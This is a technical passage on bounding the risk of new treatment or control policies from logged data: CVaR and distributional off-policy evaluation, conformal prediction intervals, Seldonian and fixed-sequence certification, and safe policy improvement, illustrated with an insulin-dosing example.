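Two groups of patients can have the same average cost and very different worst weeks. Suppose one patient in ten is frail. Frail patients have an event after 11% of standard doses and 44% of high doses, and other patients after 1% and 4%. Neither policy takes frailty into account, so the rates across all patients are still 2% and 8%.

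| Target policy, one week | All patients alike | One in ten frail |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of events | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| Weeks with three or more events | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| 95% quantile | 3 | 5 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of weeks | 3.4 | 7.1 |

### Estimating the whole distribution

Importance weighting can estimate the whole distribution of costs. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to an indicator, a number that is 1 if an episode's cost is at most x and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of the target policy's episodes that cost at most x is

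F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 1{Cᵢ ≤ x},

where wᵢ and Cᵢ are the weight and total cost of episode i. This is unbiased because the behavior policy's probabilities cancel, as they do for the average. Repeating the calculation for every x gives the whole distribution, and the operator can then compute its variance, quantiles and CVaR. Taking the variance of the weighted costs would not work, because it mostly reflects the spread of the weights.

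An operator who cares about only one threshold can use the earlier bounds unchanged. For example, a rule that at most 10% of weeks may have three or more events is a limit of 0.1 on average cost, where a week's cost is 1 if it has three or more events and 0 otherwise.

To bound several measures at once, Chandak and colleagues put a confidence band around F̂:

1. Choose a few costs as key points and compute a lower and an upper bound on the distribution at each, dividing δ among them. Chandak and colleagues use the 2015 truncation theorem for this.
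2. Extend the bounds between key points. The share of episodes costing at most x cannot fall as x rises, so the result is a band shaped like a staircase.
3. Search the band for the distribution with the largest variance, quantile or CVaR. That value is the upper bound.

The true distribution lies inside the band with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it does, all the bounds hold at the same time. The mean, quantiles and CVaR of the cost are highest at the lower edge of the band, which puts as much probability as possible on high costs.

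The weekly log has an effective sample size of only 1.3 episodes for the target policy, too few for a useful band, but it can support one for the milder policy that gives the high dose 25% of the time. If all patients are alike, that policy averages 0.70 events a week, and its worst 5% of weeks average 2.7. With key points at zero to four events and a normal approximation at each, 10,000 episodes typically give an upper bound of about 0.75 on the average and 3.3 on the CVaR. About three-quarters of the gap between 2.7 and 3.3 comes from weeks with five or more events. The log only bounds their share at about 0.13% of weeks, and the band must allow for all of them having 20 events.

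These figures come from weighting the opposite indicator, "cost above x", and subtracting the result from 1. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the two indicators estimate the same distribution with different variances. For the milder policy, the variance per episode is about 0.05 when the operator weights "three or more events" and 0.37 when the operator weights "two or fewer". The first is more precise for high costs, but, as with mirroring, only the second errs toward overstating the risk when weights are capped or actions are missing.

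Chandak and colleagues tested the band on a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a grid task with partly hidden states. Although the band covers every measure at once, its bounds on the mean were competitive with those of the 2015 method, which was designed for the mean alone. For the variance, the band often needed a tenth of the data required by the specialized method from *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021), which applies importance weights twice and uses separate samples to avoid bias. A bootstrapped version of the band was much tighter, but it has no guarantee at finite sample sizes.

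### Why tails need more data

In those tests, bounds on the variance and CVaR took more episodes to narrow than bounds on the median. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives error limits that help explain this. If costs lie between 0 and D, and the estimated distribution is wrong by at most ε at every cost, then the error is at most Dε for the mean, Dε/τ for the CVaR of the worst share τ of episodes, and 3D²ε for the variance. For a week of 20 meals (D = 20) and the worst 5% of episodes (τ = 0.05), these limits are 20ε, 400ε and 1,200ε.

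Their formula for ε depends on the largest weight and the mean squared weight. For the milder policy, it gives ε = 0.22 with 10,000 episodes, so even the average is known only to within 4.4 events. A single ε for all costs is wasteful here, because the distribution is much easier to estimate at some costs than at others.

The difficulty with tails is not just a product of loose bounds. Huang and colleagues prove in their 2022 paper that, in the worst case, every estimator of CVaR has an expected error of at least a constant times

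(D/τ) × √(mean squared weight / n).

Estimating the CVaR as precisely as the mean could therefore take up to 400 times as many episodes when τ is 5%. For the milder dosing policy it would take about 26 times as many, because the standard error from its log is about 0.012 events for the mean and 0.059 for the CVaR.

Quantiles have no such constant, because a small error in the distribution can move a quantile a long way if few episodes have costs near it. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an error bound for quantiles that is inversely related to the density of outcomes at the quantile, so the bound widens in the tails, where outcomes are sparse.

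### Modeling the distribution

A predictive model can reduce the variance here too. The doubly robust estimate works as before, except that the model predicts the probability that the cost is at most x, rather than the mean cost. Subtracting weighted predictions can push the estimate below 0 or above 1, or make it fall as x rises. Huang and colleagues correct this by replacing the estimate at each x with the highest estimate at any value up to x, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

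Their 2021 tests turned two classification datasets into single-decision problems. On one, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth of the data that weighting needed for the same error. On the other, the model was poor in small samples, and there the doubly robust estimate was worse than weighting. In 2022 they tested 200-step episodes in a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, and doubly robust estimates outperformed weighting in both. The model alone estimated the low-cost end of the distribution well but was poor at the high-cost end, which a safety check depends on. The error bound they prove for the doubly robust estimate is wider than the one for weighting because it doesn't use the model's accuracy.

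State-visit weights, which rescued the average in long episodes, do not directly give the distribution of total cost, because the tail depends on how costs combine within one episode. A Bellman equation for the whole distribution does account for this. If meals are independent, write F_k(x) for the chance of at most x events in k meals. Then

F_k(x) = 0.95 F_{k−1}(x) + 0.05 F_{k−1}(x − 1),

and 20 steps of this give the first column of the opening table. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) fits the distribution with neural networks and shows that the required sample size is the same as conventional methods need for the average alone.

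Such a method still depends on its model, and an error that leaves the estimated average unchanged can make the tail estimate wrong. If one patient in ten is frail and the model treats all patients alike, it correctly predicts an average of 1.0 events per week. But it predicts an average of 3.4 in the worst 5% of weeks, when the actual average is 7.1.

### Conformal prediction

With enough data, a confidence interval for the average cost shrinks to a point, but a prediction interval for the cost of one episode keeps some width because episodes vary even when the distribution is known exactly. Mistaking the first for the second gives false assurance. In simulations in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022), intervals from standard methods for average outcomes contained individual outcomes much less often than the intended 90%.

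Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into prediction intervals:

1. Split the log in two, and fit a model of cost to one part.
2. For each of the n episodes in the other part, the calibration set, compute a score that measures how far the actual cost was from the prediction.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted chance of a miss.
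4. For a new episode, the interval contains every cost whose score would be no higher than that one.

With 99 calibration episodes and α = 0.05, the rank is 95. If the new episode comes from the same distribution as the calibration episodes, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined set, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This requires only that the episodes be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model makes the intervals wide.

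Changing the policy breaks exchangeability. Suppose all patients are alike and the operator uses the number of events as the score. The range computed from the weekly log is 0 to 2 events, which contains 97.5% of the behavior policy's weeks but only 92.5% of the target policy's.

### Reweighting the scores

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) corrects for the new policy by weighting the calibration scores. The weight w(x, y) is the probability of cost y for patient x under the target policy, divided by its probability under the behavior policy. The method assigns the new episode's own weight to an infinitely high score and replaces the ranked score with the 95% quantile of this weighted distribution. In the dosing log, a week with no events has a weight of 0.69 and a week with three events has 2.8. The range becomes 0 to 3, which contains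 98.4% of the target policy's weeks.

These weights vary much less than the weights of whole histories because each is the average of the history weights over all weeks with the same cost. Their mean square is 1.23 instead of 7,500. If the operator knew them, the 10,000 logged weeks would have an effective sample size of about 8,100.

The method still cannot rule out very high costs. The new episode's weight depends on the cost being tested, and the weight is too large to exclude a week with 15 or more events using the log. Strictly, the method returns two ranges, 0 to 3 events and 15 to 20 events.

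In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights. Taufiq and colleagues fit one model to the behavior policy and another to the outcome of each action, then simulate outcomes under both policies. With exact weights, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size. With estimated weights ŵ, they guarantee only

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E|ŵ − w|,

where the average is over the behavior policy's episodes. An operator who ignores the change of policy in the dosing example sets every weight to 1. The error term is then 0.16, so the guarantee falls from 95% to 79%, although the actual coverage is 92.5%. The log does not reveal the size of this term, because the true weights are unknown.

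Taufiq and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated problem with four actions, 5,000 calibration records and a target coverage of 90%. The table shows the results for the largest policy change.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 91% | 10.0 |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 90% | 9.6 |
| Quantiles of the reweighted outcome distribution | 94% | 43.1 |
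| Simulation from the fitted outcome model | 87% | 8.3 |
| Conformal prediction ignoring the new policy | 85% | 9.0 |

The reweighted distribution gives everyone the same interval, so that interval has to be very long. The fitted outcome model worked better for computing weights than for producing intervals directly. Ignoring the change of policy can also make the intervals too cautious. On Microsoft data about the relevance of websites to users, ignoring the change raised coverage to 96% for the largest policy change, while the weighted method's coverage stayed between 89% and 91% for all the changes tested.

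### Selecting episodes instead

Zhang and colleagues avoid modeling the outcomes by selecting records so that their mix of actions matches the target policy's. For each record, they draw an action from a third policy, whose probabilities are proportional to π(a | s)/b(a | s), and keep the record if the drawn action matches the logged one. In the single-meal log of 10,000 doses, this third policy picks the high dose 80% of the time, so the operator keeps about 1,600 records of each dose, the mix the target policy would produce. Drawing from the target policy itself would keep about 1,000 high doses and 4,000 standard ones, the same mix as in the log.

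If the policies treat different patients differently, the selected records may contain too many patients of one kind. Weighting each patient corrects this, and the weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities. So if the log contains the correct probabilities, coverage is at least 1 − α at any sample size, no matter how poor the outcome model is. In a test with a misspecified outcome model, this method kept its coverage, but the method of Taufiq and colleagues did not.

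Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to an experiment on a short-video platform with two million daily users. The policies decided who saw a pop-up recommending the search function. The outcome was how often each user searched, and its distribution had a long upper tail. Four versions of the method covered between 89.6% and 91.0% of outcomes, compared with a target of 90%.

Selection leaves little data when episodes are long, because the drawn action must match the logged one at every decision. The operator would keep about 330 of 10,000 episodes if each covered a day of three meals, but only about one in eight billion if each covered a week of 20 meals. Weighting all the records instead of selecting some helps, as does repeating the selection and combining the intervals, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither solves the problem.

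### Prediction intervals for long episodes

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the weighted method to whole episodes. Its guarantee is for the total reward of one new episode, although the paper introduces the interval as one for the policy's expected reward. The method estimates each weight by averaging the history weights of training episodes with the same starting state and total reward. This works only if the log contains enough episodes for each combination of the two. The paper also considers training a neural network to predict the weights, but in long episodes nearly all the history weights are close to zero, so the network tends to learn to output zero.

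Foffano and colleagues also changed the score. The usual score measures how far an outcome lies outside a predicted range, on either side, and produces an interval centered on the behavior policy's outcomes. If the target policy's outcomes are typically higher, the interval has to widen in both directions to include them. They calibrate the two ends separately, so the interval can shift. An operator who needs only an upper limit on cost can calibrate the upper end alone and assign all of α to it.

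The experiments used a shop inventory problem with episodes of 20 and 40 decisions. With 20 decisions, the usual score kept its 90% coverage by widening the intervals, while treating the two ends of the interval separately gave shorter intervals and better coverage. Quantiles estimated by importance weighting with a bootstrap lost coverage as the new policy moved further from the one that produced the logs, and lost it very quickly with 40 decisions.

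In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) address decision problems that never end. They take the first k rewards from the log and draw the discounted remainder from a fitted model of future reward. The action weights then cover only k decisions, so with k = 3 the largest product of ratios in the dosing example is about 16 instead of 91 million. They sample logged segments in proportion to their weights, compute a conformal interval, repeat this many times and combine the intervals.

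Their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data, and even then the guaranteed coverage is the intended coverage minus two terms. The first is the error in the weights, as before, and the second comes from the model of the remainder and shrinks as γ^(k/2), where γ is the discount factor. Increasing k therefore reduces reliance on the model but makes the weights harder to estimate. The second term assumes that total reward varies continuously, so the result does not apply directly to a count of events.

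In two simulated problems, Gan and colleagues compared values of k from 1 to 5 using 200 or 400 logged sequences of 30 steps. Coverage was close to the intended 90% for every k, but it was too low for intervals taken directly from the fitted model. But the change of policy was mild. In one problem, the two transition probabilities moved from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.8 to 0.7.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

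The 95% in a conformal guarantee is marginal coverage, an average over both calibration logs and new patients, so the interval from a particular log may cover less than 95% of future episodes. With 99 calibration episodes, a continuous score and no change of policy, about 44% of logs give an interval that falls below 95% coverage, and 2.5% give one that falls below 90%.

A certificate needs a stronger guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the log, the interval covers at least 95% of future episodes. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) provides intervals with this guarantee for single decisions under a new policy. Other work, such as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), uses conformal methods to control the policy itself.

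Even an interval that covers 95% of all future episodes may cover far fewer for a particular kind of patient. If one patient in ten is frail, the range of 0 to 5 events contains 95% of the target policy's weeks overall, but only 52% of the frail patients' weeks and nearly all of the other patients' weeks. Conditional coverage would require 95% for each kind of patient. Taufiq and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee this exactly without further assumptions. They show that their intervals approach it as the log grows if the operator can consistently estimate both the weights and the target policy's quantiles for each patient. They call the assumption about quantiles rather strong.

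Coverage is easier to guarantee for a few groups chosen in advance. If the log records frailty, the operator can calibrate on each group separately, though each calibration then uses fewer episodes. With enough data, the ranges become 0 to 9 events a week for frail patients and 0 to 2 for the others. Separating the groups also shows that frail patients would average 5.5 events a week under the target policy, even though the average over all patients is within the limit of 1.2.

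## Choosing a policy and testing it on the same log

Every bound so far assumes the operator fixed the target policy before looking at the data used to test it. Most operators want to find a good policy as well as check it, and often have only one log for both.

### How a search defeats a valid test

Suppose 20 candidate policies all have an expected cost just above the limit, and the operator tests each one on its own log at δ = 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing its policy, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. An operator who deploys whichever candidate passes will therefore deploy an unsafe policy about 64% of the time, even though each test meets its stated error rate.

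Tests on a shared log are not independent, so the chance of a false certificate can be lower or higher than it would be with independent tests. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies on the same data can double the error rate from δ to 2δ. With 20 borderline candidates, each with a 5% chance of being falsely certified, the chance of at least one false certificate ranges from 5%, if the tests always err on the same logs, to 100%, if no two tests err on the same log.

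Searching a flexible class of policies can do worse than choosing from a list of 20. Suppose each patient's record is so detailed that no two patients match. After reading the log of 10,000 doses, the operator proposes to give everyone the high dose, except patients whose records match a logged patient who had an event after a high dose. This policy disagrees with the logged dose in every episode that ended in an event, so those episodes get zero weight and the estimated cost is zero. The empirical Bernstein upper bound is about 0.004. But new patients match nobody in the log, so they all get the high dose, and their event rate is 0.08, above the limit of 0.06. The bound holds at every sample size, but only for a policy chosen without using the data. A confidence sequence would not help, because it allows repeated looks at one policy, not a search over many.

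### One candidate, one test

The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* separates the search from the test:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's confidence bound from the test set. Return the candidate if the bound meets the requirement, and otherwise return "no solution found".

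The search can try millions of policies without raising the error probability above δ, because only one of them ever meets the test data.

Any learning algorithm could supply the candidate, but the policy with the best estimate is often a poor choice because it may differ so much from the behavior policy that its margin is too wide to pass. Thomas and colleagues therefore predict the result of the test during the search. They put the average and spread of the weighted rewards in the training set, along with the size of the test set, into the formula for the bound. Among the policies predicted to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated reward. If none is predicted to pass, they choose the one with the best predicted bound.

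In the dosing example, the operator wants to give the high dose as often as the cost limit allows. With 8,000 test episodes and a Student's t bound, the predicted bound reaches 0.06 when the policy gives the high dose 56% of the time. That candidate would fail the real test in about half of all logs, even if the event rates in the training set matched the true rates exactly. To avoid this, a later algorithm by Thomas and colleagues doubles the predicted margin during the search. Doubling it here lowers the share of high doses to about 48%, and the candidate then passes in about 94% of logs. A real training set of 2,000 episodes contains only about 32 events after high doses, so the chosen share would vary considerably from log to log.

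With very little training data, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by mixing the new policy with the initial one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, an equal mix must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. They choose the proportions by cross-validation within the training set. On the mountain-car problem, the algorithm could find improvements with 900 episodes using the exact truncation bound, and mixing reduced that to 400.

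Using a fifth of the log to search for a policy widens the margin on the test by about 12%, but the effect on what can be certified can be small. In a dosing log whose event rates match the true rates, the largest share of high doses that the t bound can certify falls from 57% with all 10,000 episodes to 56% with 8,000. Using half the log for the search would lower it to 53%.

An operator can also repeat the procedure, running each accepted policy to collect new data. The guarantee then applies to each round separately, and over k rounds the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can grow to kδ. Thomas and colleagues recommend a version that keeps old test episodes for later rounds, although this weakens the guarantee. The result of one test affects which policy runs next and which candidate the search proposes, so later candidates are no longer independent of the old test data. They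 judge the effect of this dependence small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. In their experiments at δ = 0.05, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time on mountain car and never on a small grid task or in an advertising simulator. The advertising result is weak evidence because it rests on only ten trials.

### Placing the constraint on the algorithm

In 2019, Thomas and colleagues extended this approach from policies to machine learning in general. Write a(D) for whatever algorithm a returns when it receives the data D, and g for a measure of harm that is above zero when the result is unacceptable. For a cost limit, g(π) = C(π) − L. An algorithm is Seldonian if

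Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the only source of chance is the data.

They rejected two formulations that look more natural. The first requires the chosen policy to be safe with probability 1 − δ, but a given policy is either safe or unsafe. The second lets the algorithm return any policy that the data show to be safe with confidence 1 − δ. This repeats the mistake of the 20 tests, because with N policies to choose from, the chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as Nδ. The Seldonian definition avoids this problem by applying the 1 − δ guarantee to the search and the test together.

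The user, who may be a doctor with no training in statistics, defines harm. In the version for policies, the user scores how harmful each logged episode was, for instance by marking the episodes where something went wrong, and does not need to know which policies cause harm. The algorithm must then ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that it does not return a policy with a higher expected harm than the old one. A user can impose several such constraints, each with its own δ. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the researchers, explains that the guarantee is only probabilistic because an algorithm that required certainty could never act.

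"No solution found" counts as an acceptable result, which makes sense when the old policy can continue. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit problems where someone has to make a new decision even if no solution is found.

A quasi-Seldonian algorithm, like the "semi-safe" ones described earlier, relies on an approximation such as Student's t. The authors ask designers to state such assumptions, and they object to calling an algorithm Seldonian if its guarantee holds only when averages are exactly normally distributed.

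Their own tests include predicting which of 43,303 Brazilian students would earn high grades, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the chosen definition in fewer than 5% of trials at every sample size. Two existing algorithms designed for fairness each failed under at least one definition, often when the training set was small. When data were scarce, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned no solution or a less accurate one. Researchers have since applied the framework to training language models.

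### The insulin experiment

The dosing experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Before each meal, a formula sets the injection:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are two numbers that a physician has to tune for each person. An episode was one day with three meals of random size and timing. Each day's CF and CR came at random from a range that a physician might have proposed, and that range included settings that often cause dangerously low blood sugar. The algorithm could replace the range with any of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of its size.

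Because there were only 27 candidates, Thomas and colleagues did not split the log. They computed a t bound for each candidate and one for the original range, and divided δ = 0.05 equally among the bounds. The algorithm returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those that passed the safety test. The comparison algorithm used the same estimates without the test.

In the 200 trials, only the comparison algorithm, which always changed the dosing, made low blood sugar more common, and it did so mainly with short logs. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm proposed its first changes after about a month of data, and with about five months it proposed one in every trial. The comparison algorithm needed roughly 75 days of data before 95% of its changes were harmless. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began proposing changes often at about that point, so the safety test caused little delay.

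No failures in 200 trials means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1.5%. That low rate depends partly on a good predictive model. The experiment used a second simulated patient, who responded similarly to the first, as the model to reduce the variance of its estimates. Without this model, the algorithm made low blood sugar more common in some trials, though in well under 5% of them. The main results concern one simulated adult, and further tests covered all ten adults in the simulator.

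The new dosing rules also increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint allowed. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm met that limit.

### Testing many candidates on the whole log

Dividing δ equally among the candidates, as in the insulin experiment, is called a union bound or Bonferroni correction. The bounds then all hold with probability at least 1 − δ, so the operator can pick any candidate that passes. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) use this method to choose among four policies for an agent that has to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In a two-player version of blackjack, an algorithm without a safety test often picked a policy that broke the requirement. With the t bound, their algorithm did so rarely, and only on very small logs. With an empirical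 Bernstein bound it never did, but it needed about 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies. They still had to split the log to fit the model for their doubly robust estimates.

With 27 candidates, a union bound widens the t margin by about 76%, while setting aside a fifth of the log widens it by 12%. Even with two candidates, the union bound widens the margin by 19%. The margin grows slowly after that, and with a million candidates it would be only 3.2 times as wide as with one. But each bound would then have an error probability of one in 20 million, and the normal approximation behind the t bound is least reliable at such small probabilities.

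A uniform bound can cover infinitely many policies by using what they have in common, whereas a union bound would give each policy a δ of zero. In the dosing example, the cost of every policy that ignores patient details depends on just two event rates. The operator can compute an upper bound for each rate, with an error probability of δ/2 per bound. These upper bounds are about 2.3% for the standard dose and 9.2% for the high dose. Together they bound the cost of every mix of doses, so the operator can choose the mix after seeing the log. Policies that distinguish 20 kinds of patients would need 40 event rates, each estimated from fewer doses, so the margins would be much wider. For the policy that memorized the log, a uniform bound would have to allow for a separate rate for each dose in every record, so it would certify nothing useful.

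*Learn then Test* (2021) describes fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction when the candidates have a natural order. The operator lists the candidates before seeing the test data, usually starting with the one most likely to be safe. The operator then tests them in that order, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Every candidate that passed is certified.

The procedure can issue a false certificate only if the first unsafe candidate on the list passes, because otherwise testing stops before reaching any other unsafe candidate. The chance that this first unsafe candidate passes is at most δ, no matter how many candidates follow.

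The dosing policies have such an order, so the operator could test a 25% share of high doses, then 30%, and so on. The first share that breaks the limit is 70%, and it passes its test in only about 2% of logs. The table uses normal approximations to compare the largest share of high doses that each method certifies at δ = 0.05 in a log whose observed event rates match the true ones.

| Method | Episodes in the test | Largest certified share |
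|---|---|---|
| One policy, fixed in advance | 10,000 | 57% |
| Split, one fifth for the search | 8,000 | 56% |
| Fixed sequence, steps of five points | 10,000 | 55% |
| Bounds on both event rates | 10,000 | 54% |
| Union bound, 27 candidates | 10,000 | 51% |

The fixed sequence does worse here only because its steps are coarse. The figure for splitting is a best case, since the search has to estimate the right share from the training data.

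The guarantee holds whatever the order of the list, but a poor order can make the procedure certify much less often, because one early failure ends the testing. To reduce this risk, *Learn then Test* includes a version that starts from several points on the list and divides δ among them. In its experiments, both versions certified far more than a Bonferroni correction did. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the method to set the length of recommendation lists. It starts with short lists, which are almost certain to meet the error limit, and lengthens them until a test fails. When policies differ in many ways, there may be no obvious order, and splitting the log is usually simpler.

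### Certifying the training data instead

Haroon and Fleming use fixed-sequence testing to certify that at most a quarter of the episodes in their training set are unsafe. They train a network on pairs of short clips, each labeled only with which clip is safer, and use its scores to rank whole episodes. They test the top 15% of the ranking first, then larger selections up to the top 70%, using their 200 labels from randomly drawn episodes. They then train a policy to imitate the largest selection that passed, or a cautious uncertified selection if none did.

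With 12 possible selections, the fixed sequence produced a certificate in 65% of runs on one navigation task, compared with 30% for a Bonferroni correction. The labels came from the benchmark's cost function, so the results do not show how well the method would work with labels from human judges.

Three examples show why an operator should not judge a policy by the certificate for its training data:

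- On a task with a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well under the permitted quarter. The policy's average cost was still 58.9, against a budget of 20.
- Another method trained policies only on episodes that were within budget. Those policies exceeded the budget on three of twenty tasks.
- The test can also be too strict. It counts an episode with a cost of 26 and a budget of 25 as fully unsafe, so a selection can fail the test and still produce a policy that stays within budget.

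To certify the policies themselves, Haroon and Fleming trained five for each task, ran each one for 2,000 new episodes, and computed an empirical Bernstein upper bound on its expected cost at δ = 0.1. On ten of the fifteen tasks, all five policies had bounds within budget. The average cost was within budget on two other tasks. On one of them, a bound of 26.1 slightly exceeded the budget of 25. On the other, two of the five policies had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, although all five came from the same procedure.

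The number of episodes mattered because an episode's cost could be as high as 1,000. With 100 episodes, the part of the bound that depends on this range would add about 71, far more than the budgets of 20 and 25. With 2,000 episodes, it adds about 3.5. Each of the 75 bounds holds separately, but the paper does not claim that they all hold at once.

Running the policies was harmless in a simulator, but in a hospital it would be the trial the operator hoped to avoid. The operator could instead keep part of the log out of training and use importance weights on that part to bound the finished policy's cost.

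### How many certificates are false

Even when the operator tests each policy properly, δ does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose an organization tests 1,000 candidate policies over several years, each on fresh data at δ = 0.05. If 900 are unsafe and 5% of those pass, 45 unsafe policies get a certificate. If the other 100 are safe and half of them pass, 50 safe policies get one. Of the 95 certified policies, 47% are then unsafe.

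The guarantee limits the joint probability that a policy is unsafe and passes, but the organization cares about the conditional probability that a policy is unsafe given that it passed. That conditional probability depends on how many candidates are unsafe and how often safe ones pass. If the safe candidates passed only 10% of the time because the logs were short, 82% of the certified policies would be unsafe.

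These figures assume that every unsafe candidate is close to the limit, where the test is most likely to err. In the harmful dosing variant, where the target's cost is 0.07, the policy would almost never pass a t test on 10,000 episodes. An organization with long logs, whose unsafe candidates are far above the limit, will therefore issue far fewer false certificates.

Haroon and Fleming measured both probabilities for their training-set certificates by redrawing the 200 labeled episodes thousands of times. The table shows results for four of their tasks, with δ = 0.1.

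| Task | Draws that gave a certificate | Draws that gave a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| CarGoal1 | 33% | 4.2% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |

On every task, the procedure issued a false certificate in fewer than 10% of runs, as the guarantee requires. But on PointGoal2 essentially every certificate it issued was false, because it passed a policy only when the labeled sample happened to look cleaner than the data as a whole.

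The probability that a certificate is false equals the joint probability divided by the chance of issuing a certificate, so it is at most δ divided by that chance. At δ = 0.1, at most 20% of certificates are false if a procedure certifies half the time, but if it certifies 5% of the time, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. An operator with one log does not know the chance of issuing a certificate, but Haroon and Fleming estimate it from the same 200 labels and report the resulting bound with each certificate. They checked the bound in 40 combinations of task and training run. It held in all 24 where at least a tenth of draws gave a certificate, but in only one of the other 16. A simpler estimate, which ignored that the selection had been chosen for passing, put the chance of a false certificate at 4% on average when the true figure was 43%.

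## Improving on the current policy without raising its cost

The dosing policy that gives the high dose half the time has an expected cost of 0.05, within the limit of 0.06. But the baseline, the policy now in use, has a cost of only 0.032, so switching would cause about 180 more low-blood-sugar events per 10,000 meals. A hospital might refuse such a change even though the new policy is within the limit.

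A relative limit, C(π) ≤ C(π_b), where π_b is the baseline, would rule the change out. It is also less sensitive to missing records. If nurses log only half of all events, regardless of which dose caused them, a policy with a true cost of 0.12 can pass a test against a limit of 0.06, but comparing it with the baseline still shows which policy has the higher cost. However, a relative limit protects patients only as well as the baseline does.

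The operator can test a relative limit by averaging (w − 1) × cost over the log. This average estimates C(π) − C(π_b), so the policy passes if an upper bound on that difference is at or below zero.

A policy that ignores patient details can't give the high dose more often without raising the cost. But suppose the log records which patients are frail. One in ten are, and their event rates are 11% after the standard dose and 44% after the high dose, compared with 1% and 4% for the others. A policy that never gives frail patients the high dose can give it to 44% of the others at the same cost as the baseline. With a log of 10,000 episodes whose event rates match the true ones, a t bound on the difference in cost certifies such a policy if it gives the high dose to at most 37% of the others. At 37%, a third of all patients get the high dose, compared with a fifth under the baseline.

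### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement means finding a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, performs worse than the baseline by no more than a small permitted loss ζ. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposes a rule known as SPIBB. If an action appears fewer than N times in a given state in the log, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action in that state. It gives the state's remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

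Suppose the baseline gives some kind of patient a standard dose 70% of the time, a high dose 25% and a half dose 5%, and only the half dose appears in the data too rarely to meet the threshold. SPIBB keeps the half dose at 5% and assigns the remaining 95% to whichever of the other two doses has the higher estimated value. It then re-estimates the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing. A looser variant can lower the probability of rarely seen actions but not raise it. This variant has no guarantee, but it was even safer in the paper's experiments.

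The guarantee for the strict rule limits the loss relative to the baseline to

(4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × log(2|S||A| × 2^|S| / δ)) − estimated improvement,

where V_max is the largest possible total reward or cost, γ is the discount factor, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The formula is far too loose for the dosing problem. In the variant where insulin lingers, there are two states and two doses, and at γ = 0.95 the discounted total cannot exceed 20 events. The log of 10,000 weeks contains nearly 8,000 records of the rarest combination. With a threshold of 7,500 and δ = 0.05, the first term is still about 66 events, when the baseline's discounted total is 0.64. Reducing it to 0.1 events would take some 3.3 billion records of each combination.

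Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, also conclude that such bounds need huge amounts of data to be useful. When they tuned SPIBB for performance, they chose thresholds of 7 and 10. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) aims to reduce this requirement by using known structure in the environment. For now, an operator should use SPIBB to find a promising candidate policy, then test it on separate episodes.

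A policy can beat the baseline on reward and still be unsafe. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield, which restricts the policy to actions that are provably safe under a model. They build the shield from the log and knowledge of which states are unsafe. Shielding improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

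### A budget for uncertain changes

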